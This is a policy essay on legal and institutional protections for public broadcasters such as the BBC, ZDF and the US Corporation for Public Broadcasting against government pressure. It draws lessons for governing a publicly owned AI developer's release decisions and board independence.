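The law that created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting allowed no more than five of its nine directors to come from one party. Directors served six-year terms, three of which ended every two years, so a President usually needed two rounds of appointments to choose a majority. The law did not say whether the President could dismiss directors before their term ended.

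By April 2025 four of the nine seats were vacant. On 28 April a White House official emailed three of the remaining five directors, Laura Ross, Diane Kaplan and Thomas Rothman, to tell them that President Trump had ended their appointments with immediate effect. Because earlier Presidents and Senates had left so many seats empty, dismissing three directors would remove a majority of the sitting board.

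The corporation and the three directors sued the next day. They argued that Congress had created the corporation as a private body, outside the government, and had forbidden federal officials to direct or control it. The corporation also relied on a change to its bylaws that barred anyone, including the President, from removing a director without the votes of two-thirds of the other directors.

On 8 June Judge Randolph Moss refused an emergency order protecting the directors, because they had not shown that they were likely to win or would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. But the three kept serving, and in July the Justice Department sued to remove them. Nine days later the law cancelling the corporation's funding took effect.

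The party-balance rule did not help in this dispute because it restricted appointments to the board but not removals. The directors kept their seats, but this did not save the corporation, because a government that fails to replace a board can still take away what the board controls.

### Charter expiry

When a charter expires, the government draws up the next one, which gives ministers something close to a power to dismiss the whole board, as the government's own *Information Sheet* (2016) acknowledged.

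Rona Fairhead became chair of the BBC Trust in 2014, for a term due to end in 2018. The 2016 charter replaced the Trust with the present board. David Cameron's government had said she would lead the new body for the rest of her term, but Theresa May's government decided to hold a competition for the post instead, and Fairhead withdrew. There were good reasons for a competition, but no minister had to show that she was unfit.

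That renewal also lengthened the charter from ten years to 11. Advanced Television's *BBC Charter and Agreement published* reported the argument that this would take debates about the BBC out of the election cycle. In 2016 the next elections were due in 2020 and 2025, so a charter ending in 2027 would have expired between elections. Britain then voted in 2017, 2019 and 2024, so it is largely luck that the end of 2027 still falls between elections.

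The charter deadline would be just as dangerous for the BBC if it were moved. In its 2025 consultation paper, the UK government recognised that the corporation "would cease to exist at midnight on 31 December 2027" if no new charter replaced the current one. A government would probably never let this happen, because most voters use the BBC. But the BBC has more to lose than ministers if talks run late, so it has more reason to give way, as it did over free licences in 2015.

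The consultation paper mentioned that the Bank of England and the British Film Institute have charters without an end date. It did not propose one for the BBC, and the government said it still wanted regular reviews. But on 16 March 2026, Nandy told the Society of Editors that the BBC would get a permanent charter.

According to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, the Conservative MP Damian Hinds asked Nandy in July what was permanent about a permanent charter if ministers would still renegotiate the BBC's remit, structure and funding every ten years. Nandy answered that "in practical terms there is no difference", except that nobody would question the BBC's right to exist. Hinds objected that the BBC could not exist without funding. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting supports his point, because it had no expiry date and still closed after Congress withdrew its funding.

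The value of a permanent charter depends on what happens when the BBC and the government fail to agree on new terms. If the old terms and income continue until both accept new ones, the BBC can refuse a bad offer and keep operating. If its income stops on a fixed date, it still faces a deadline even though the charter is permanent. For an AI developer, a useful rule would be to continue its existing budget and powers, with the budget rising by a set formula, until parliament publicly votes to change them.

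The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) objects more broadly that ministers would keep their powers over appointments and funding, and could still change the charter by passing a law. The campaign group also complained that Nandy announced the plan barely a week after the public consultation closed.

Another campaign group, Better Media, opposes permanence because, it argues, the media are changing too fast to give one old institution permanent constitutional protection. It would accept a somewhat longer charter with stronger democratic oversight. The objection is stronger for AI, since a charter written in 2020 for a developer of language models would not have covered most of what such models do now, and parliament would need some way to revise it. But parliament can require a review every few years without making the developer's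 existence depend on the result.

Demos, a London policy institute, would make the charter permanent and much harder to change. Its *Cross-party MPs back a stronger, more independent BBC* (2026) describes a "public lock" under which any amendment that threatened the BBC's future would need a supermajority in all four of the UK's legislatures, after a citizens' assembly had discussed it. This would give a minority in any one legislature a veto, much as Saxony-Anhalt had over the German broadcasting levy. Northern Ireland's assembly did not function for about five of the seven years from 2017, so it could not have approved an amendment during that time.

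### Taking ministers out of appointments

Nandy told the committee in July that she wanted to remove the "political appointments", meaning the four Nation Members, from the BBC board because they had damaged its reputation and the staff's confidence in its leaders. She would almost certainly add workplace representatives to the board for the first time. Ministers would give up four of the five seats they fill but would still appoint the chair, the most valuable of the five.

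She defended this on grounds of accountability, saying that Parliament had called her in to explain one BBC crisis after another. But Parliament can question the chair whether or not a minister chose them. During the crisis of November 2025, the Commons committee invited Samir Shah, the current chair, and Gibb to give evidence themselves.

The committee's report of 1 October 2026 argued that the charter review should make the BBC more independent "in fact and in perception", according to UK Parliament. The committee's recommendations, as listed by Demos, include an end to political appointments, a permanent charter and a formal public consultation every ten years. The committee also wants the government to consider the ability to remove board members, which the Gibb dispute had left unclear. The Media Reform Coalition's response, *MPs’ proposals fail to match the scale of crises facing the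 BBC*, called the report a "wasted opportunity" on both political appointments and funding.

The media scholar Catherine Johnson told the committee that fewer than half of the respondents to a recent BBC survey believed the corporation was independent (*Written evidence submitted by Professor Catherine Johnson*). She proposes an independent panel to appoint the people in charge. VLV, a group that represents viewers and listeners, proposes the same in its *Culture Media and Sport Committee BBC Royal Charter Review inquiry response* (2026), and Demos wants an Independent Appointments Commission.

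Somebody also has to appoint the appointments commission. If ministers do, they keep indirect influence, as in Sweden, where the extra step slows a government down but does not exclude it. Judges, universities or the heads of other public bodies could name the commissioners, but they would tend to choose people from their own circles. A commission for an AI developer would face a further difficulty, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for, or own shares in, the developer's competitors.

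The board could also choose all its own members. The BBC's board already chooses nine of its 14. This would keep ministers out of appointments completely, but a board that had made a serious mistake would choose the people who judged it, and members with a shared blind spot would probably recruit others who had it. Nandy described a "gulf" between what BBC staff told her and what senior managers and the board did, which suggests that a largely self-appointing board can lose touch with its own organisation.

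Having ministers make appointments has not reliably made a public broadcaster's leaders accountable. In February 2016 a Commons committee found that the BBC's director-general was "effectively accountable to no one" (Mann 2016, *MPs*). At the time, ministers chose every member of the BBC Trust, which was supposed to supervise the director-general.

### Boards that citizens choose

Some campaigners want the public to help choose or supervise the board. The Media Reform Coalition wants people to have "a direct and active democratic role" in running the BBC, and has promoted turning it into a mutual, an organisation owned by its members. Licence payers could then elect some or all of the people in charge. Nandy told the committee that she had looked closely at proposals for this from two former ministers, Tessa Jowell and Francis Maude, but called the National Trust "quite a cautionary tale".

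The National Trust, a conservation charity, lets its more than five million members elect part of its governing council. Since 2021, a pressure group that objects to the charity's politics has put up its own candidates. They have mostly lost, but only a small share of members vote, so a well-organised minority can have influence far beyond its size. At an AI developer, that minority might be a political party or the customers of one popular product.

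Choosing citizens by lottery avoids this, because nobody can campaign for a place. Demos proposes a standing Citizens' Panel of 100 to 120 people, representative of the public, with real power to hold the BBC to account. If a lottery chose 110 adults from a country where 40 per cent supported the governing party, the panel would include about 44 of its supporters on average, and the chance that they would form a majority is little more than 1 per cent. The real figure would depend on who accepted, since most people refuse and the organisers have to correct for that. Even so, a government could hardly pack such a panel without interfering with the draw.

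Demos describes its panel as a separate voice for the public interest and leaves appointments to the commission. But a panel like this could also approve or reject the commission's choices, which would partly address the worry about who appoints the appointers. Its members would need to judge whether a candidate had answered questions honestly about past jobs, shareholdings and friendships with ministers. Ordinary people make similar judgements on juries, and members could do this without understanding how to test a model for dangerous abilities. They would still depend on somebody to discover the facts, as the committee that approved Sharp did.

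Demos also proposes a Conduct Panel to investigate complaints about board members. In November 2025 Nandy and her opponents had only their own readings of the word "unfit" to rely on. An independent investigation could have found evidence that justified dismissing Gibb, or cleared him, before any minister had to decide.

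## What courts and statutes have enforced

British governments have settled most of their disputes with the BBC by negotiation. In Germany, such disputes often reach the Federal Constitutional Court, which has ruled against governments over broadcasting at least five times since 1961. The court relies on Article 5 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, which guarantees freedom of both broadcasting and the press. An AI developer would have no equivalent clause, so the court's reasoning matters here as much as its rulings.

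### Adenauer's television company

Jäckel recounts that Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, believed the British occupiers had set up public broadcasting in a way that favoured his Social Democratic opponents. In July 1960 Adenauer founded a company to run a second national television channel. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *First Television Case* (1961), he planned it with state premiers from his own political camp and told the Social Democratic premiers nine days before the founding date. When the premiers sent counter-proposals, he refused to postpone the founding.

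Adenauer had wanted the states as partners, but none would join, and by the end of August the federal government owned every share. The government could nominate ten of the maximum 15 members of the company's supervisory council. The council would appoint the director and issue programme guidelines. A state-owned AI developer could easily have the same structure.

Hamburg and Hesse, both governed by Social Democrats, sued. *Adenauer-Fernsehen*, a short history from Germany's civic education agency (bpb), says the court's interim order in December 1960 had already decided the channel's fate. In February 1961 the court ruled the company unconstitutional because the Basic Law left the organisation of broadcasting to the states, and the federal government could not avoid this by using an ordinary company. The court also found a breach of Article 5, under which all significant groups in society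 must have influence in a broadcaster's governing bodies. The states then founded ZDF, which went on air in April 1963.

The case depended on plaintiffs, Hamburg and Hesse, that had powers of their own to defend, much like the regional governments that Lohmann credits with protecting the Bundesbank. In a more centralised country, perhaps nobody with the same motive would have had the right to sue.

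### Rulings on the broadcasting fee

In 1982 the German states included an extra 20 pfennigs in the monthly television and radio fee of DM 16.25, to raise DM 140 million for trials of cable television. Some Bavarian viewers sued to get the money back, arguing that 99 per cent of households did not benefit from cable. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Cable penny decision* (1994) rejected their challenge to the 20 pfennigs but declared the whole procedure for setting the fee unconstitutional.

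The judges reasoned that whoever sets the fee can influence what a broadcaster makes, because programmes cost money. Even a threat to hold the fee down can lead a broadcaster to do what politicians seem to want. A court cannot easily correct this afterwards, because nobody can calculate exactly how much a broadcaster needs without first deciding which programmes it should make. The court therefore cannot tell from the figure whether a state premier chose it for a good reason or a bad one.

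The judges concluded that the protection had to come from the procedure for setting the fee. Parliaments could still change media policy through an open broadcasting law, but not through the fee. If they departed from an expert assessment of the broadcasters' needs, they had to give reasons a court could check, such as the burden on households.

A court would have the same difficulty with a model's release date. Nobody can calculate how many weeks of testing a model needs, so a judge who knew only that a minister had chosen April could not tell whether the minister was thinking of hospital patients or of the May election. If the law allowed only certain reasons for choosing a date and made the minister publish the reasons for the choice, the judge could examine them.

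The states later wrote the expert commission into law and removed state officials from it. But they kept the rule that all 16 states must agree, although the judges had asked them to consider changing it. In 2005 they raised the fee by 88 cents instead of the €1.09 that the commission had recommended, and in 2007 the broadcasters won in court again. The states may depart from a recommendation if their reasons are good enough, but the court found that these reasons were not. A report carried by AIB, a broadcasters' association, slightly overstated the ruling by saying that the states had no power to overrule the increase.

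The next dispute arose because all the states had to approve a change to the fee. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Successful constitutional complaints regarding the First Amended State Media Treaty* (2021), 15 states had approved an increase of 86 cents from January 2021, and only Saxony-Anhalt had not. The state argued that it had tried for years to persuade the others to reform public broadcasting. The court ruled that it could not pursue reform by withholding its approval, and that a state that wanted a lower fee had to persuade all the others to agree.

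The court itself put the increase of 86 cents a month into effect from 20 July 2021. It had refused to do so in December 2020 because the broadcasters could manage without it for a limited time. It did not backdate the increase to 1 January, which left the broadcasters about €225 million short over those 200 days, estimated from the levy's 2025 revenue. But the court said the states must take the shortfall into account when they next set the fee.

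In the dispute now before the court, several states refused a licence fee increase partly because the broadcasters had large reserves and reforms were pending. The argument about reforms is weak under the 2021 ruling. The argument about reserves is stronger because it concerns how much households need to pay. ARD and ZDF filed their complaint on 19 November 2024 (Etteldorf, 2025, *ARD and ZDF lodge constitutional complaint regarding licence fee increase*), and the court has postponed its ruling twice, according to SatelliFax.

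In 2025 the court rejected a complaint by rbb, the broadcaster for Berlin and Brandenburg, against a law that required a minimum amount of regional programming. The minimum was small and left journalists free to decide what to say. By the same reasoning, a parliament could require an AI developer to serve schools and hospitals without controlling how its models answered.

### The limit on politicians at ZDF

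In November 2009 conservatives on ZDF's administrative council, which supervises its management, blocked a new contract for the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. The governments of Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg later asked the Constitutional Court to review the composition of ZDF's councils. Politicians and officials then held 34 of the 77 seats on the larger television council, or 44 per cent, which was enough to block any decision that needed a three-fifths majority, including the election of a director-general.

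The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) limited representatives of the state to one third of each council and applied the same limit to committees, because committees often settle a decision before the full council votes. It counted party representatives as part of the state for this purpose, since parties compete for public office, but it did not count judges or university staff. It also barred the states' prime ministers from choosing the supposedly independent members themselves, as they had done for 16 seats.

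The court also required ZDF to publish information about its councils' work and said that members could lose their seats only for important reasons. Until then, the governments and parties that sent members could recall them at any time. If a minister could recall a member of an AI developer's safety committee the day before a vote, the minister could influence the result without a majority on the board.

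The states signed a new treaty on 18 June 2015 (Moritz, 2015), 12 days before the court's deadline. Brender had left ZDF five years earlier, and the ruling could not undo the decision that had started the case. It did make it harder for politicians to dominate later decisions about editors.

### European law

In Manole v Moldova, journalists at Teleradio-Moldova, the state broadcaster, complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2002 that managers had banned certain words and topics and kept the opposition off the air after the Communist Party came to power. In September 2009 the court ruled that Moldova had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. It found that Moldovan law had not adequately protected the broadcaster from political control, and told the country to change the law.

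Under Manole and Others v. Moldova, a government can violate Article 10 by failing to pass protective laws, even if no minister gives a written order. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cited the case in 2014 when it held that states must not let one political group or the government dominate a broadcaster. But the Manole judgment came seven years after the complaint, and by then voters had already taken away the Communists' majority.

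The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation, sets more detailed rules for public media. Its Article 5, which has applied since August 2025, requires open procedures for appointing the heads of public broadcasters and terms long enough to make them independent. Governments may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, under criteria already set in national law, and those dismissed can challenge the decision in court. Funding must be adequate, sustainable and predictable. Each country must also have an independent body or mechanism to monitor compliance.

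The European Media Freedom Act is an EU regulation, so a dismissed director of a public broadcaster can rely on it directly before a national judge. Enforcement by the European Commission is slower. The Commission opened proceedings against Hungary in December 2025 over several parts of the Act, including the rules on public media. The Commission cannot reinstate anyone, and it normally has to win two successive cases at the EU's Court of Justice before a government pays a fine. A government may also ignore or dispute rulings, as Polish governments have done.

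An AI developer would probably fall outside the Act, which covers services whose main purpose is to provide programmes or press publications under somebody's editorial responsibility. A state could copy Article 5 into the developer's founding law, but its parliament could repeal it.

### American rulings on speech and money

American judges have used the First Amendment's protection of free speech to protect public broadcasters. In FCC v League of Women Voters (1984), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a law that barred stations from broadcasting editorials if they took grants from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. It did so partly because a station that received only 1 per cent of its income from the corporation could not broadcast an editorial even with its own money. The BBC had accepted a similar ban on broadcasting its own opinions in 1926.

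The ruling limited the conditions Congress could attach to funding but didn't oblige it to provide any. That distinction decided the practical result of NPR's challenge to President Trump's May 2025 order, which told federal agencies to stop funding NPR and PBS. Judge Randolph Moss ruled on 31 March 2026 that the order violated the First Amendment. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump's directive cutting off funding for NPR and PBS violates*, he said the order's message was that the two broadcasters "need not apply for any federal benefit" because the President disapproved of their coverage.

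The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the ruling does not affect Congress's decision to withdraw the funding. The corporation that had distributed most of that funding had already voted to dissolve. An Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026) said the ruling's practical effect was unclear, partly because of the damage already done. The White House implied it would appeal, according to News From The States.

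NPR and PBS could prove Trump's motive because he had stated it in a signed order. The German judges assumed in 1994 that politicians would usually hide such motives. If the White House had quietly let grants lapse and blamed the deficit, Judge Moss would have had much less evidence of motive. A minister who has read his ruling would probably be more careful about what they wrote to an AI developer.

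### Dismissing the members of independent agencies

For 90 years, American law allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal without cause. The Supreme Court established this in Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 decision about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, one of its commissioners, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in Trump v Slaughter and overturned the 1935 decision. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), the President can now dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power without cause.

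On the same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, for alleged misconduct. The majority held in Trump v Cook that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The vote was five to four (DLA Piper, 2026). Jones Day (2026) describes the exception as narrow and dependent on the long history of independent monetary policy.

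Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the two decisions were in "serious tension". Talking Points Memo quotes her summary of the rule in Slaughter, under which an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. An AI safety board could not use the Federal Reserve's historical argument, because the board would be new.

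According to DLA Piper, the dissenting justices in Slaughter thought the decision would expose members of agencies including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to dismissal by the president. The commission decides whether a reactor is safe enough to operate, which makes it perhaps the closest American counterpart to a board that decides whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Trump had already dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025.

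Sanders introduced his sovereign wealth fund bill 11 days before the ruling. The bill's seven commissioners would have almost exactly the protection from dismissal that Slaughter had, and they would use shares taken from private companies to influence how those companies behave. A court would probably call that executive power, so the President could then dismiss them all at will.

A corporation that only trained and released its own models would have a better argument, because it would not enforce anything against anyone. In the majority opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power. But Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. The argument would weaken if Congress also asked the corporation to license its competitors'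 models, which is another reason to keep a public developer separate from the regulator.

### How long courts take

Broadcasters can wait years for a judgment, and circumstances often change in the meantime:

| Dispute | Time from the government's act to the judgment | Position by then |
|---|---|---|
| Adenauer's company | 7 months | An interim order had already stopped the channel |
| Cable penny | Almost 11 years | The cable trials had long ended |
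| Brender and ZDF | 4 years 4 months | Brender had left |
| Saxony-Anhalt | 7 months | The broadcasters had gone 200 days without the increase |
| Trump's order on NPR and PBS | 11 months | Congress had cancelled the money |

If a minister ordered a developer in April to release a model it had finished in February, even a seven-month case would end in November, long after the election. Only an interim order could stop the release in time. The German court granted one against Adenauer's company but refused one over Saxony-Anhalt's veto. Judge Moss refused one to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's directors partly because they had not shown irreparable harm.

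A developer might find irreparable harm easier to prove than a broadcaster would, because a court can order lost income repaid later but can't take back instructions a model has already given to attackers. The minister could argue that patients would lose months of help from the model, and a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh these harms within days. Parliament could avoid this rushed decision by passing a law that suspends any disputed order to release a model until a court has ruled on it.

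### The constitutional basis an AI developer would lack

Judge Moss relied on a principle that protects expression by people outside government, which covers NPR and PBS because they are private organisations. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, the Supreme Court held that a corporation counts as part of the government under the First Amendment if Congress created it to serve public aims and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its board. If a publicly owned AI developer met that test, the First Amendment would restrict what it could do to its users but probably wouldn't protect it from the President.

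In 1980, public television stations in Alabama and Houston cancelled *Death of a Princess*, a drama that had angered the Saudi government. Viewers sued, but a US federal appeals court ruled in 1982 that they could not force the stations to show it. Several of the judges added that state-owned stations have no First Amendment rights of their own. On that view, if a President ordered a federally owned developer to make its model praise the government's record, neither the developer nor its users would have much of a free-speech case.

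American courts have not settled the separate question of whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used a Character.AI chatbot, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A developer can argue that it makes editorial choices when it trains a model to answer in a certain way, and that users have a right to receive the answers. Opponents can argue that no person chose the particular words or read them before the user did. Even if a private company won this argument, a state-owned one could still lose its case, because the speech would be the government's own.

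Germany might offer more protection, since its Federal Constitutional Court treats public broadcasters as having rights against the state that created them. In 2014 the court justified its special rules for broadcasting by citing the medium's wide reach, speed and power to influence people. An AI model that millions of people asked about politics would have a similar place in public debate, so the court might extend those rules to the model's political answers.

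These protections would be harder to extend to safety decisions. A three-month delay to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks is more like a decision about whether a medicine is ready for sale than an expression of opinion. The Basic Law also protects freedom of research, which could cover the staff's choice of test methods and their right to publish the results. But the right to publish a warning does not include the right to decide when the state puts a product on the market.

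Citizens could instead argue that a minister who removed a safeguard had exposed them to serious danger, breaching the state's duty to protect life under the Basic Law and the European Convention. Courts usually leave governments a wide choice of how to meet this duty. In 1978 the German court upheld a nuclear power law although some risk to the public remained. The claim would also do little for the developer's independence, because a minister who personally made a safe decision would have met the duty.

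Ordinary administrative law may therefore be more useful than the constitution. In 2001 Britain's highest court ruled that the leaders of Westminster council had acted unlawfully in the late 1980s by selling council homes in marginal wards to attract Conservative voters. The council had a legal power to sell homes, but could not use it to win elections. A minister who used a legal power over the developer's releases to win votes would be open to the same challenge, especially if the developer's charter stated what the power was for.

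That case depended on internal documents that showed what the council's leaders were trying to do. At an AI developer, such evidence would probably come from staff. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so an American safety officer could be fired for an honest internal memo unless another law protected the officer. European law offers more protection. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Iacob Guja, a press officer whom Moldova's prosecution service had dismissed for giving a newspaper letters that suggested political pressure on prosecutors. The prosecution service reinstated him but dismissed him again within weeks, and he did not win a second judgment until 2018.

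## Government pressure that broadcasters withstood, wholly or partly

Pressure on a broadcaster rarely reaches a court. The people who run it usually have a few days to refuse, comply or compromise. Most of the BBC's famous acts of resistance included a concession.

### The General Strike of 1926

In May 1926 more than a million and a half workers went on strike in support of coal miners whose employers wanted to cut their pay. Most newspapers could not print, so radio became the main source of national news. Winston Churchill, the chancellor, was running an emergency government newspaper, the *British Gazette*, and wanted to take over the BBC as well. The BBC was still a private company, and its licence let the government take over its stations in an emergency.

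On 5 May the Home Secretary privately told John Reith, who ran the BBC, what Churchill was planning, according to the history *Nine Days in May*. Churchill objected to impartiality itself, complaining that Reith had "no right to be impartial between the fire and fire-brigade" (International Churchill Society, 2013).

Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, did not support him, as John Crawley, a former BBC news editor, recalls in *Goodbye to SOGAT* (Crawley, 1980). But the cabinet formally decided against a takeover only on 11 May, the day before the strike ended, so Reith worked under the threat of one for almost the whole strike. He let a government official check the bulletins. He would have let Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, speak on air, but kept him off when ministers objected. He also held back the Archbishop of Canterbury's appeal for compromise for several days.

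The BBC reported statements from the trade unions, but the University of Warwick, which holds records of the strike, describes the company's independence as "nominal" and its broadcasts as heavily skewed against the strikers. Reith himself wrote in his diary on 11 May that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial".

The BBC became a public corporation without first having been a government department, and in that sense Harding is right to present the story as a victory for Reith. But Baldwin got much of what a takeover would have given him, without the blame. A minister with a reserve power to take over an AI developer might never need to use it, if the board brought forward the April release to avoid a takeover.

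### Suez

The BBC conceded less in 1956, when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal and Anthony Eden's government prepared to take it back by force. In August the BBC turned down a talk by Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, who supported Eden. Eden complained to the BBC's chair, Alexander Cadogan, and the BBC then let Menzies speak. Cadogan was also one of the British government's directors of the Suez Canal Company.

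By November British aircraft were bombing Egypt, and Britain was divided over the war. Eden defended it on television and radio on 3 November. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, asked for the right to reply, and the BBC let him broadcast the next evening against the government's wishes. He urged Conservative MPs to get rid of Eden. The BBC's overseas services, including the Arabic one, also went on reporting British opposition to the war.

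The Foreign Office paid for those services. Ministers threatened to cut the grant by £1 million and put a Foreign Office liaison officer in the services' building. The BBC accepted the officer and continued to report the criticism.

The most dramatic claim about Suez, that Eden had a legal order drafted to take over the BBC, comes mainly from a 1968 memoir by Harman Grisewood, a senior BBC official who had heard it from Eden's press secretary. Historians have found little in the government's papers to support it. The reply to Eden is much better documented. It owed a lot to a 1947 agreement between the BBC and the main parties, which allowed for a reply when a minister's broadcast was controversial. The BBC's managers could therefore point to a rule that Conservatives had accepted in calmer times instead of having to invent one during a war.

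### A minister's letter and a strike

In the summer of 1985 the BBC planned to show *Real Lives: At the Edge of the Union*, a documentary about two elected politicians in Northern Ireland. One was Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), and the other was a hardline unionist. Margaret Thatcher had just called for the media to starve terrorists of "the oxygen of publicity". On 29 July her Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, who had not seen the film, wrote to ask the BBC's chair not to show it.

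Brittan had a legal power to forbid the broadcast but did not use it. He would have had to defend a ban in the Commons. His letter left the decision to the BBC's governors, all of them government appointees. They broke with convention by watching the film in advance, then cancelled it against the advice of the BBC's managers while the director-general, Alasdair Milne, was on holiday.

BBC journalists went on strike on 7 August, the day the film was due to air. Journalists at the commercial news service ITN joined them, and Britain had almost no broadcast news that day. The BBC showed the film in October, with a short added sequence of the aftermath of an IRA bombing. The strike was probably not the only reason the BBC showed it, since Milne and his managers also wanted to, but it drew public attention to what had been a dispute between the governors and a few executives.

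The government could also act more slowly, through its choice of chair. The chair died in 1986 and was succeeded by Marmaduke Hussey, whom Harding describes as Thatcher's choice. In January 1987, within 18 months of Milne restoring *Real Lives*, Hussey and the governors forced him to resign. The film was only one of several disputes that had turned them against him.

Refusing to work is a strong defence for broadcasters because a news service needs its staff every hour. An AI developer's engineers would have similar power over a minister who wanted a model's answers slanted, since somebody would have to retrain and test the model. They would have much less power over the April release, because a handful of people can put a finished model online while everyone else is on strike. The safety staff could stop the release only if the rules required one of them to sign off on it.

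Staff can also use this power against the people responsible for caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. If a publicly owned developer's staff were eager to release a model, perhaps because their bonuses depended on it, they would be useful allies for a minister who wanted the same.

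### Orders in writing

The BBC had learned in the 1950s that it could gain from making ministers give their orders in writing. For about ten years it had voluntarily avoided broadcasting on any subject that Parliament was due to debate in the next fortnight. In 1955 it told the government that it would stop doing so unless formally instructed to continue. The Postmaster-General issued the instruction, and people who had hardly noticed the voluntary practice ridiculed the order. The government suspended the order at the end of 1956.

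That instruction relied on the power to forbid broadcasts that Mitchell-Thomson had reserved in 1926. Later versions of the licence required the minister to give notice in writing and allowed the BBC to tell the public that it had received the notice. The BBC's present agreement with the government keeps a similar power.

Douglas Hurd, Brittan's successor, used the power on 19 October 1988. He told the Commons that broadcasters could no longer carry the voices of people representing 11 organisations in Northern Ireland, or of anyone speaking in their support. The list included the IRA and loyalist paramilitary groups, but also Sinn Féin, a legal party with a member of parliament and dozens of councillors. Hurd exempted election campaigns and proceedings in Parliament. A matching order covered commercial television and radio.

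Because the order was written down, lawyers could look for its limits. The Home Office confirmed that it applied only to a person's own voice. Broadcasters could therefore show Gerry Adams, Sinn Féin's president, speaking while an actor read out his words, and some actors became good at matching his lip movements. In 1994 the BBC comedy series *The Day Today* satirised the order with a fictional Sinn Féin politician who had to inhale helium during an interview to make him less credible.

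A group of journalists also challenged the order in court. In 1991 they lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, because the judges thought a reasonable Home Secretary could have made the order. The BBC complied throughout and did not sue. Despite the court case and the mockery, the ban lasted until September 1994, when John Major's government lifted it two weeks after the IRA declared a ceasefire.

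The ban also kept more off the air than its text required. The Glasgow University Media Group found that Sinn Féin's appearances on network television news fell by more than 60 per cent in the first year, although editors could still have shown them with subtitles. The regulator of commercial radio told stations not to play a song by the Pogues about six men wrongly convicted of bombing pubs in Birmingham. Editors left material out when they were unsure what the order covered or did not want the trouble of finding out.

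Even so, a written order is much easier to resist than a letter like Brittan's. Viewers in 1988 knew who had silenced Adams, and a caption often reminded them. Opponents could quote the order, test its wording and demand its repeal. Brittan's letter had no legal effect, so nobody could ask a judge to cancel it. An AI developer's charter might therefore let ministers give it written orders, provided that they publish each one and that users who ask about a forbidden subject see a notice naming the minister.

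On 5 June 2019, Australian federal police searched the ABC's Sydney headquarters under a warrant for material behind its "Afghan Files", a set of 2017 reports about alleged unlawful killings by Australian special forces. The military had asked the police to find whoever leaked the documents used in the reports. An ABC editor described the search on Twitter as it happened, and noted that the warrant allowed police to "add, copy, delete or alter" data. The government denied any part in the raid, and nobody has shown that it was involved.

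The ABC kept its reports online and challenged the warrant in court, but a judge upheld it in February 2020. That October, prosecutors decided not to charge the reporter, Dan Oakes. David McBride, the army lawyer who had leaked the documents, was sentenced in 2024 to five years and eight months in prison. The broadcaster was almost unharmed, but other officials with something to report saw that they could be imprisoned for leaking it. A safety engineer who leaked test results from a state-owned AI developer could face the same risk, especially if the government had classified them as secret.

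### When the broadcaster has made a mistake

Broadcasters have found it hardest to resist when their critics were partly right. A British government dossier on Iraq said that Iraqi forces could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. On 29 May 2003 the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan said on the radio that the government probably knew this claim was wrong when it published it. Alastair Campbell, Tony Blair's head of communications, demanded an apology. The BBC's governors met on 6 July and backed the corporation without establishing whether Gilligan's notes supported his words.

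Gilligan's source was David Kelly, a government weapons expert. Journalists learned his name with the government's help, and he died on 17 July. Blair appointed a judge, Lord Hutton, to investigate. In his report of 28 January 2004, Hutton concluded that Kelly had taken his own life, that Gilligan's allegation was unfounded and that the BBC's editorial checks were defective. The BBC's chair, Gavyn Davies, resigned that day. Greg Dyke, the director-general, left the next day after the governors withdrew their support, and the acting chair apologised "unreservedly".

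Thousands of BBC staff protested and many paid for a newspaper advertisement defending Dyke, but he did not get his job back. In 2004 the staff were disputing a judge's report, not demanding that the BBC show a film, as its journalists had been able to do in 1985. The BBC had lost two leaders over a part of Gilligan's story that he could not support, but he had been right that something was wrong with the 45-minute claim. Six months later an official review of the intelligence found that the dossier should not have included the claim without explaining what it referred to.

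Much the same happened in November 2025 over *Panorama*'s edit of a Donald Trump speech. The programme had joined two remarks that Trump made 55 minutes apart on 6 January 2021, which gave the impression that he had called directly for violence. The BBC broadcast the programme a week before the 2024 presidential election. The BBC's standards committee learned of the problem from an internal report in January 2025 and discussed it again in May. Samir Shah, the chair, told MPs that the BBC should have dealt with it then (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of the BBC*, 2025).

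Instead, the Daily Telegraph published a leaked memo in November, and the BBC said almost nothing of substance for nearly a week. Its news department was ready to apologise for joining the clips, but Shah thought that was inadequate because the real fault was the impression the edit had left. By the time he had settled on an apology, the director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, had resigned.

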